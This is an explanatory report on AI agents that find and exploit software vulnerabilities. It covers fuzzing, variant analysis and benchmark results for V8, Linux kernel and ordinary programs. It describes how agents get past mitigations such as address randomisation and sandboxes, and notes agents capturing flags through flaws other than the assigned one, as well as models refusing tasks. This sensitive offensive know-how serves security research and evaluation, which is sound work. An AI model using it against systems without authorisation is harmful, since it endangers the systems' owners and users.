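This checking makes the tests more laborious. A simple keyword search of the commands that revealed the flags was almost useless, because it matched 28.2% of the genuine attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported successes. Milner and colleagues had to reconstruct the whole sequence of actions to tell the two apart.

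Old benchmarks are also still useful for testing weaker models, which fail many of the tasks. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses InterCode-CTF to test small models that people can run on their own hardware. To compare the strongest models, evaluators need tests that they do not pass every time. Anthropic considers CyberGym more representative than CTF tasks. In CyberGym, agents must reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source projects from short descriptions. In single attempts, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

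## How agents search for vulnerabilities: code reading, fuzzing and variant analysis

An agent searching for a zero-day doesn't get the short description of the flaw that a CyberGym task includes, and the programs it searches are large. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) reports a median of 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code for the projects in its benchmark. No agent can study all of that closely in one run, so it has to choose where to look and what to try.

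Security researchers have three established methods for this, and agents now use all of them, often in combination.

| Method | Starts from | Produces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | Source code | A suspected flaw and an input that tests it | The agent cannot trace how outside data reaches the flaw, or overlooks a check that blocks it |
| Fuzzing | A program that runs, and sample inputs | Inputs that crash the program | Random changes never satisfy the program's input rules |
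| Variant analysis | A past fix | Other places with the same mistake | Code that looks similar turns out to be safe |

### Reading the code

Carlini and colleagues have the model rate each file by how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet or checks logins gets a 5. In a photo viewer, the file that decodes pictures from strangers would rate much higher than one that lists the names of colours. The agents start with the highest-rated files and work down the list. This saves money, but the ratings are the model's guesses, and the agents may never reach a flaw in a low-rated file.

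The most serious result of the thousand or so runs on OpenBSD was a flaw from 1998 that lets an outsider crash the machine over the network. To find it by reading, the agent had to connect two mistakes that look unimportant separately, both in the code that tracks which data has arrived. The first is that the code checks the end of a range of numbers but not the start, which is normally harmless. The second is that another piece of code mishandles a case that can arise only if a number is below one value and also above a larger one. This can happen because the computer stores these numbers in a fixed number of bits, so comparing two that are far enough apart gives the wrong answer, and the missing check allows numbers that far apart. A reviewer who noticed only the second mistake could reasonably dismiss it, because the case looks impossible.

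Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found the 16-year-old flaw described earlier, along with several others. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and stores the numbers in a table, where one special value means "no piece here". The counter has no upper limit, so in a frame with enough pieces, a real piece gets the special value. Ordinary videos have only a handful of pieces per frame, far too few to reach that value. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Human reviewers and fuzzers had missed it ever since.

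The human reviewers agreed with the model on severity 89% of the time, which is good evidence about the reports they saw but doesn't measure how many flaws the agents missed. Carlini and colleagues also say they have thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but outsiders could examine very few of them because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the findings at the time of writing. For some of the rest, the researchers published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld documents, so others can later confirm that the researchers had those documents at the time.

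*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a more structured way to read code, using earlier Claude models. Without using a language model, the system first splits a project into functions, works out which functions call which others, and keeps only those that outside input can reach, such as the functions that answer web requests. A model then judges which of the remaining functions are exposed to attack and looks for flaws in them. Next, it plays the part of a remote attacker who has only a web browser and no administrator password, and tries several ways to exploit each flaw. Finally, it writes a test for each flaw that survives this step and runs the test in a container.

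| Step | Left in all eight projects | Left in OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Extract all functions | 64,132 | 15,232 |
| Keep those that outside input can reach | 2,281 | 390 |
| Keep those exposed to attack | 586 | 49 |
| Flag possible vulnerabilities | 376 | 28 |
| Simulate an attacker | 190 | 3 |
| Reproduce in a container | 144 | 1 |

The whole evaluation cost $1,461, or about $10 per reproduced finding. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the first filter. Two workflow automation platforms, Flowise and n8n, accounted for 113 of the 144 reproduced findings. Of the total cost, $443 went to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which yielded one finding.

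The true number of vulnerabilities may be lower than the 144 findings suggest, because the model wrote both the attacks and the scripts that reported whether they had worked, and Chen's audit showed how unreliable such scripts can be. The filters could also remove real flaws, because assuming that an attacker has only a browser is sensible for a website but strange for an encryption library, which other programs call directly. Korda and Evron also acknowledge that the system mainly looks for dangerous uses of outside input and isn't designed to notice missing safeguards.

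Models from companies other than Anthropic can also carry out a search like this. In a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the security researcher Niels Provos describes a harness in which one agent directs the others using a running journal of what they have tried and found, without reading the code itself. Each agent starts with an empty context and reads the journal, so a long investigation doesn't overload any single agent. With GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI whose weights are public, the harness found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, which cuts off part of a large number when it calculates how much memory to set aside. The agents also built a test for the flaw, and a memory-error detector confirmed the result.

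An investigation cost about $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet, although it used an average of 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per run, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models. Provos's results only partly support his conclusion that the harness matters more than access to a restricted model, because he used the stronger Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the GLM finding was, and a smaller model he tried couldn't run the workflow. He has also withheld the library's name until its maintainers finish their response, so others can't yet check the finding.

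*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 searching for vulnerabilities and writing fixes, and found several recognisable kinds of failure. Some agents located suspicious code but could not trace the full path from the program's input to the flaw. Others lacked specialist knowledge, for example of cryptography or of how processors work. Agents also filled their context with long files and printed output, or gave up after a few wrong guesses. Those that didn't understand the code often tried arbitrary inputs, which resembles fuzzing but is slower and more expensive.

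### Fuzzing with a model's help

A fuzzer runs the photo viewer on a huge number of altered pictures and watches for crashes, without needing to understand the code. Modern fuzzers also use coverage feedback, in which the compiler adds markers to the viewer that record which parts of its code run. If an altered picture reaches code that no earlier one did, the fuzzer saves that picture and alters it further, so it gradually gets deeper into the program.

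Suppose the viewer accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte sequence. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess at all four is right about once in 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, attempts. If the viewer checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer saves that input to build on. It then needs about 256 attempts per byte on average, or 1,024 in total. But if the viewer compares all four bytes at once, a guess with three correct bytes leads to the same code as a guess with none, so the fuzzer again needs about 4.3 billion attempts.

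This probably helps explain why fuzzers missed the FFmpeg flaw. Ordinary videos already run the flawed code. Adding a few more pieces per frame runs no new code, so coverage feedback doesn't guide the fuzzer towards the enormous number of pieces needed to trigger the flaw.

Even so, Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which has continuously fuzzed important open-source projects since 2016, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 of them. Fuzzing can be slow, though, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in these projects. Models can help by writing drivers, supplying starting inputs and sorting crashes.

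The photo viewer can open a file by itself, but a library is only a collection of functions for other programs to call. To fuzz a library, someone has to write a small driver program that passes data from the fuzzer to one of these functions. (The literature usually calls this a fuzzing harness, which is unrelated to the harness that runs an agent.) Each driver reaches only part of the library, so a large library may need dozens of drivers. To write a driver, a model can read how other programs call the function, write a similar call, compile it and correct the errors. The driver must also follow the function's rules, because passing a value that no real program would pass, like the empty value in Chen's audit, can cause meaningless crashes.

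Provos used a model-written driver to test the OpenBSD flaw, which was in code he had added himself in 1998. In his first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, but his container couldn't start an OpenBSD virtual machine and the agent produced no proof. He then guided Claude Opus 4.6 to write a fuzzer for the one function involved. The fuzzer searched the possible values systematically in seconds and narrowed the trigger to a range of two values out of 4.3 billion. The model then built a second driver that reproduced the crash in a full virtual machine.

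This is weak evidence about searching, because Anthropic had already publicised the flaw and Provos pointed the agents at the relevant code. But it shows how code reading and fuzzing complement each other. A fuzzer that sends random network traffic to a whole operating system has little chance of hitting two values in 4.3 billion. Once an agent has found a suspicious function by reading the code, it can run that function alone and test it very quickly. Provos's harness now starts with a driver for a single function, tests several components together if necessary, and uses a complete virtual machine only for the final proof.

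The fuzzer also needs starting inputs, known as seeds. A real picture is a much better seed than random bytes because it already satisfies most of the viewer's rules. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, examined in *SoK* how its finalists used models to produce seeds. The teams asked models to write Python scripts that generate seeds rather than the seeds themselves. This makes sense because a script can calculate a checksum or compress data exactly, which a model writing bytes directly would often get wrong. When the fuzzer got stuck, several teams also had a model read the condition blocking progress and write an input meant to satisfy it. Most teams passed the models' failed attempts to the fuzzer as well, because a few random changes might make a nearly correct input cause a crash.

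A successful fuzzer produces too many crashes. One team's system generated over 1,200 inputs for a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources and stopped. All the teams grouped similar crashes automatically, and two also had a model judge which ones were equivalent. Groups that are too broad hide real flaws. The proxy program Shadowsocks contained five planted buffer overflows in one function, and systems that grouped crashes by function counted them as one. Another planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away a valid discovery.

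### Results from the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the competition's final in August 2025. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, in isolated networks with access only to the competition's servers, the software needed to build the targets, and the language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched.

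The teams combined language models with fuzzers and other tools, so these totals don't show what the models contributed. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same targets three times, for up to six hours each. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The teams found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed and, judging by DARPA's total, 32 of the 34 that it found.

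Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the 22 additional discoveries. Nearly all the teams already used parallel fuzzing, and one team that added only language models to it found several flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Many of these flaws required an input with a complicated format, such as a PDF file containing a form, or data that the program first decompresses or decodes. A model can learn the format from the code and write a suitable input. The models struggled when an input had to pass through encryption, because they made mistakes in the calculations.

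But in 15 of the 22 cases, the system was told which recent code change to examine. This is realistic for a company that checks each change before release, but it is much easier than searching a whole program, so these cases provide little evidence of how well a model can search one. The organisers also supplied the drivers, and they did not score five tasks that lacked them. *SoK* lists writing drivers automatically as a goal for future competitions. Work on this had already begun. *AIxCC Finalists and Tools Comparison* mentions SHERPA, a driver-writing tool developed in connection with the challenge.

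The competition's best-known cost figure, about $152 per task, covers more than finding vulnerabilities. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof of a vulnerability, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle of related results. The presentation gives total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real vulnerabilities in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 per vulnerability. This probably overestimates the cost for a single system, because it includes patching and because several teams often paid to find the same flaw.

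Reliability also had a large effect on the results. The second- and third-place teams were competitive early on, but their systems stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that dependably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Variant analysis

Variant analysis starts from a vulnerability that someone has already fixed. Suppose the photo viewer's developers fix the code for one picture format, which had assumed that the size declared in the file was always correct. An agent can read the fix, identify the faulty assumption, and look for it elsewhere, perhaps in the code for thumbnails or another format. It then builds a picture to test each place it finds. The agent can do this offline if the workspace contains the project's version history.

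Google built its vulnerability-hunting agent, Big Sleep, around this idea. Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, an earlier project that gave language models a set of tools for security research. According to ITPro, Naptime aimed to "reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher". Big Sleep is a collaboration between Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that attackers kept exploiting flaws closely related to ones that developers had already fixed. The team also thought that models would do better with a concrete starting point than with an open-ended search.

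For their first large test, the researchers collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and removed the trivial ones. They gave the agent a change and its explanation and asked it to look for related problems that remained in the current code. In the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent first modified a test that came with the change and ran it. The test failed because the workspace's copy of SQLite lacked an add-on. The agent then found a built-in feature that used the same code and wrote a new test, which crashed the program.

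The cause was a special value, −1, in a field that normally holds a column number. One function treated it as an ordinary column number and wrote outside its buffer. The FFmpeg flaw also involved confusing a special value with an ordinary one. The researchers reported the SQLite flaw in early October 2024, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release.

SQLite's fuzzers had missed the flaw because one driver didn't include the affected feature and another contained an older version of the code. When the Big Sleep team ran a fuzzer on the same program that their agent had used, it still didn't find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. Adding the relevant keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary didn't help, apparently because coverage was a poor guide to this flaw. Even so, the team cautioned that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective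 as their agent.

The case is also an imperfect example of variant analysis. The flaw was only loosely related to the change that the agent started from, and the agent was vague about the mistake it was looking for until the program crashed, after which it explained the cause clearly. The past change may have helped mainly by leading the agent to an interesting part of the code, which Project Zero says often happens to human researchers too.

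In 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep and Google's threat analysts had identified a critical SQLite vulnerability that attackers knew about and were about to use. The analysts' information about the attackers helped Big Sleep find it. In August 2025, Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in programs including FFmpeg and the image software ImageMagick. Google kept the details confidential while developers worked on fixes, so the number is weak evidence of how serious the flaws were or how much human work went into finding them.

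CyberGym provides broader evidence that past fixes are a good place to search. Its agents were only supposed to reproduce old flaws, but 759 of their inputs also crashed the repaired versions of the programs. Wang and colleagues investigated these crashes and found 18 cases in which the original fix was incomplete. They also found nine zero-days that were present in the latest versions and had existed for an average of at least 969 days.

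Variant analysis finds only bugs similar to ones already known. Code that resembles a known bug can also be safe because another part of the program checks the data first. For example, a declared picture size is harmless in the thumbnail code if the viewer has already compared it with the actual amount of data. The agent therefore has to test each suspected variant, as it would a suspected bug found by reading code.

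### Reproducing a described flaw and finding an unknown one

CyberGym's flaws come from 188 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. In the main version of the benchmark, the agent gets the code from before the fix and a description, with a median length of 24 words, that usually gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. Among the best systems in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of all the flaws, and GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a random sample of 300. GPT-5 reproduced only 7.7% when the researchers allowed it minimal reasoning before each step.

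Scores have risen quickly since then. A summary page for *CyberGym* lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Differences in harnesses and limits may account for part of the rise, since the agents in the 2025 model comparison had to stop after 100 steps.

A description helps so much because it removes most of the search. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and an agent has time to examine 20 of them properly. If it picks them at random, it has a 2% chance of examining the file with a particular flaw. If it builds a working input 60% of the time when it examines the right file, its overall chance is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. A description that names the right file raises the chance to 60%. File ratings fall between these cases. The description also confirms that a flaw exists, which gives the agent a reason to continue after several failures.

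Wang and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-4.1, which reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given a description and 3.5% without one. But this comparison makes open-ended searching look harder than it is, because the agent got credit only for the benchmark's target flaw, and real programs contain others. If the program in the example above had ten flaws, each with an independent 1.2% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰, or about 11%.

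Shi and colleagues tested this more directly with 920 known flaws. They gave agents the code without a description and asked them to find a vulnerability, demonstrate it with a crash and repair it. Any vulnerability counted as a success, and a separate check showed whether the repair also stopped the benchmark's target crash. In another version, the agents received a crashing input and only had to write the repair. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and $10, except in the last row, where runs had no spending limit.

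| Model | Found any crash | Found and repaired a flaw | Repair covered the known flaw | Repaired the known flaw when given the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

GPT-5.4 found some way to crash the program in about two thirds of the tasks but repaired the known flaw in only 22%. An agent is therefore much more likely to find some vulnerability in a program than a particular one. Once an agent has found a crash, it can usually write a repair that passes the tests, though Shi and colleagues warn that a small fraction of these repairs only hide the crash.

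The last two rows show how much a spending limit can affect such scores. Opus 4.6 is expensive per token, and without the $10 limit it found crashes in 66% of the tasks instead of 40%. Running a failed task again helps much less unless the agent learns from the failure. Shi and colleagues report that most tasks that failed once failed again without guidance, but when they gave Opus 4.5 a summary of each failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, its success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%.

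Memory of published flaws seems to matter less here than in CTF tasks. Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended, at 19.4% and 18.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on the older flaws and 13.0% on the newer ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but memory could still have a moderate effect. Carlini and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on zero-days, which a model can't have memorised. Epoch AI notes that near-maximum scores on many benchmarks obscured the difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in early comparisons.

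In the largest open-ended test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched 1,748 programs from the current versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which exposed 7 distinct zero-days, and GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which exposed 22. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the total was 25. Carlini and colleagues later ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects, which produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of their five severity levels. Mythos Preview therefore produced crashes at about 8.5% of the entry points, compared with 3.2% of the programs for GPT-5. However, the targets and harnesses differed, and the 595 crashes probably include repeated discoveries of the same flaws.

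## How a bug is turned into a working exploit on a local binary

Most of the crashes in that scan of a thousand projects gave the model little or no control over the program. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what code the program runs next. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It reached level 5 on ten programs, all fully patched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never went higher.

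Suppose the surplus data from an oversized picture overwrites an address that the photo viewer is about to jump to. If the new address is random, the viewer jumps to a meaningless place and crashes. An attacker wants it to jump somewhere useful, so they have to work out which bytes of the picture overwrite the address, find where code and data are in the viewer's memory, and get past any mitigations. Some flaws never allow this. For example, one that can only overwrite memory with zeros might crash the viewer every time without letting anyone take it over.

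A model that is good at finding flaws may be bad at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In 29 other attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but didn't finish the exploit.

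These numbers count successful attempts, so a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of the 181. The exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which is the engine on its own. To attack a Firefox user, an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences.

### The exploit ladder

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers, numbered from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and checks each capability automatically. This design shows how close failed attempts came to a working exploit, which a count of finished exploits would not.

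| Tier | What the agent achieves | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Reach the code | The engine runs the lines that the fix later changed | A special build records which lines ran |
| 4. Trigger the flaw | The vulnerable version misbehaves | The fixed version behaves differently on the same input, or a memory-error detector reports a fault |
| 3. Primitives inside the engine | The agent can locate and forge JavaScript objects, and read or change the memory that holds them | The checker creates new objects and random values, and the agent's code has to find, return or change them |
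| 2. Primitives outside the sandbox | The agent learns where parts of the program are, and can read or write anywhere in its memory | The checker puts secrets outside the sandbox and repeats the same kind of test |
| 1. Run chosen code | The agent redirects the program and then runs its own instructions | The program has to jump to a random address, and then take on a random name that JavaScript can't set |

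The sandbox between tiers 3 and 2 is a mitigation in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 keeps a web page's objects in an isolated region of memory, and references inside the region can't normally point outside it. An attacker who corrupts objects in the region can rewrite the page's own data but can't yet access the rest of the program's memory.

Tier 1 tests for code execution by checking whether the exploit has changed the name of V8's main thread to the checker's random string. The operating system stores a name for each thread in a running program. V8 never renames its main thread while it runs a page, and JavaScript has no command to do so. If the name matches the string at the end, the attacker's own instructions must have run.

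An agent keeps credit for each primitive it demonstrates, even across separate submissions. It can therefore develop the parts one at a time, but a run credited with several tier 2 capabilities may not have produced an exploit that combines them.

### Where each group of models stalls

The ExploitBench tests from May 2026 cover 41 V8 flaws that Google had already fixed. The agent gets the source code, a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. V8's standard defences stay on. Each run lasts at most 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by a tool call. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times per flaw and credited it with everything it achieved in any run. In the main arm, every model used the same simple harness. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier.

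| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside | Primitives outside | Ran chosen code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
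| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

The four models at the bottom could trigger some of the flaws but rarely or never built a primitive from one. The next four built primitives inside the engine but mostly didn't get past the sandbox. Mythos Preview, the only one of the nine that the public couldn't use, got past the sandbox on 21 flaws and ran its own code on 18 of them. The first two columns are less informative because the patch shows where the flaw is and sometimes comes with a test that triggers it.

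GPT-5.5 came closest among the public models. On one flaw it achieved everything except running its own code, and it did that too when Lee and Brumley replaced their harness with OpenAI's Codex CLI. That run took 165 turns and cost $17.80. Codex CLI also cut GPT-5.5's average cost from $51 to $10 per run and raised the number of flaws for which it obtained primitives inside the engine from 13 to 20. The better harness helped, but much less than a better model did.

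In a third arm, the harness sent the agent messages during the run, for example telling it to continue when it stopped early. This raised GPT-5.5's score for primitives inside the engine from 13 to 22. Gemini's score fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection failures. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws in this arm. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines both arms and counts 21 flaws on which Mythos Preview succeeded at least once.

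The kind of flaw mattered a lot for the public models. They did best on flaws where V8 wrongly treats one type of data as another while handling WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. This code is fairly self-contained, and an agent can follow it from start to finish. Flaws in the just-in-time compiler are harder because the agent has to understand how several optimisation stages affect each other and when each one runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

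On the 18 flaws where the model ran its own code, it did so in a median of two runs out of three. All 123 of its runs in the main arm cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws. That is far more than the few dollars it can cost to produce a crash, but less than the $10,000 Google pays to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use.

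At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits worked almost every time, while the published exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the approach it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

Lee and Brumley doubt that the public models failed because they ran out of turns, since many stalled with plenty left. They also say that each stage takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures show much smaller increases. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview had its first primitives after about 40 turns, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

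Memorization may also explain some successes, since all 41 flaws are public and people have written about how to exploit them. Copying an old exploit with fixed addresses wouldn't be enough. An audit found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses, and none earned credit. But a model could still have memorized the general method for exploiting a flaw and adapted it, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out.

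Accounts also differ on who made the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude trials and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the results much, because an automatic checker leaves little room for generous scoring.

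### Ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel

ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, covers much more software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't see the patch. It then has two hours to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to get the flag.

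A filter blocked most of the workspace's internet access but let agents download standard software packages and the tools for building V8. An agent in a fully isolated workspace could do the same work if the operator had installed those tools beforehand.

In the main test, the researchers switched off several standard defences, including address randomisation and the V8 sandbox. They then switched these defences back on and reran the tasks each model had solved.

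| Model | Captured the flag | Used the intended flaw | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
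| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task counts as solved only if the agent used the intended flaw. By that standard, Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 13.4%. GPT-5.5's runs cost about $35 each, or roughly $260 per solved task. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, so a perfect score may be impossible.

In one successful run, GPT-5.4 built a working exploit from a five-line input that crashed only a test build of V8. On the release version, the same input caused a harmless error message. The agent worked out the underlying mistake and found another way to trigger it that let it read memory beyond the end of an object. It used this to gain the ability to read any address in the program, then took control and retrieved the flag. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its own code.

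The kernel tasks separated the models most sharply. All programs on a computer share the kernel's memory, so an agent can't easily predict its layout. Many kernel flaws also depend on two events happening in a particular order within a tiny fraction of a second, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one kernel task. OpenAI's researchers have since used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to develop working exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. The article doesn't mention how many vulnerabilities the model attempted or which defences were on.

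Some low scores reflect a lack of persistence. Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw wasn't exploitable, and its runs lasted only 14 minutes on average. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had switched off the providers' safety filters where they could. (With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 got nowhere.)

The two-hour limit cut off 24% of Mythos Preview's runs and 36% of GPT-5.5's. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks towards the end, while Opus 4.6 solved almost none after the first 30 minutes.

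Different models also solved different tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, and all the models together solved about 190 within two hours. The longer runs raised the total to 239. Someone who can use several models therefore has a better chance of solving a task than the table shows for any single model.

### Captured flags and intended flaws

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 without exploiting the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found two main explanations. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the rest of the program, sometimes with a fuzzer. The programs were old versions, so an agent might also have remembered a different flaw in them.

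A maintainer who wants to know how serious a particular bug is needs the lower number. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the number of flags is a better guide to what the agent could do to that program. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were almost equal by that measure, with 226 and 210 flags.

A flag doesn't show which flaw the agent used, so two judge agents read each successful transcript. To test the judges, human experts labelled 58 transcripts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with all 58 labels, and the one based on Opus 4.6 agreed with 56. When the judges disagreed, a person decided.

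Anthropic's own trials, including all the Mythos Preview runs, used only the Claude judge. In the test, this judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used the wrong flaw, and it made no other mistakes. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would belong among the other flags. The sample is small, but the error is unlikely to change the overall results.

### How much the mitigations helped

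Turning the defences back on stopped most of the exploits. Mythos Preview could still solve 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them, GPT-5.5 could solve 21 of its 120, and the five weaker models together could solve only three.

The drop probably exaggerates the effect of the defences, because some tasks would have failed on a second attempt anyway. If Mythos Preview succeeds two times out of three, as it did in the median case on ExploitBench, rerunning its 157 solved tasks with no changes would give about 105 successes, and the defences would account only for the fall from 105 to 45. A rerun without the defences would have settled this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

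The reruns also leave out tasks that a model failed the first time. The model might have solved a few of those on another attempt, even with the defences on, so Mythos Preview might be able to solve more than 45.

Some mitigations only make an attack slower. Suppose the photo viewer restarts after every crash and chooses one of 256 positions for its code each time. An attacker who always guesses the same position needs 256 attempts on average, which a program can make in minutes. With 268 million positions, the same approach is impractical for most purposes. Carlini and colleagues expect mitigations that rely on tedium to become much weaker, because a model can repeat a tedious task thousands of times. They think hard barriers will remain more effective, and count address randomisation in the kernel as one.

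The ExploitGym results suggest that the two are hard to tell apart. Some agents got past address randomisation in ordinary programs by changing only part of an address and guessing the few bits that were still unknown. Others got around address randomisation in the kernel by tampering with data they could find without a leaked address, or by measuring tiny timing differences that reveal the kernel's memory layout. In V8, agents escaped the sandbox through weaknesses that human researchers had already published.

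Defences in the Linux kernel stopped Mythos Preview from attacking over the network. The model found many flaws that let it write outside the permitted memory, some of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but Carlini and colleagues had no working remote exploit after several thousand scans. It did better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, combining two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases.

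A mitigation can also be missing from the vulnerable function. Many compilers put a secret value, called a stack canary, next to a buffer and check it before the function finishes, to detect overflows. The compiler hadn't done this for one FreeBSD function with an overflow. Carlini and colleagues noticed only because the model tried to exploit it, and they might have dismissed the overflow as unexploitable if they had only read the code.

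### How the test design affects the scores

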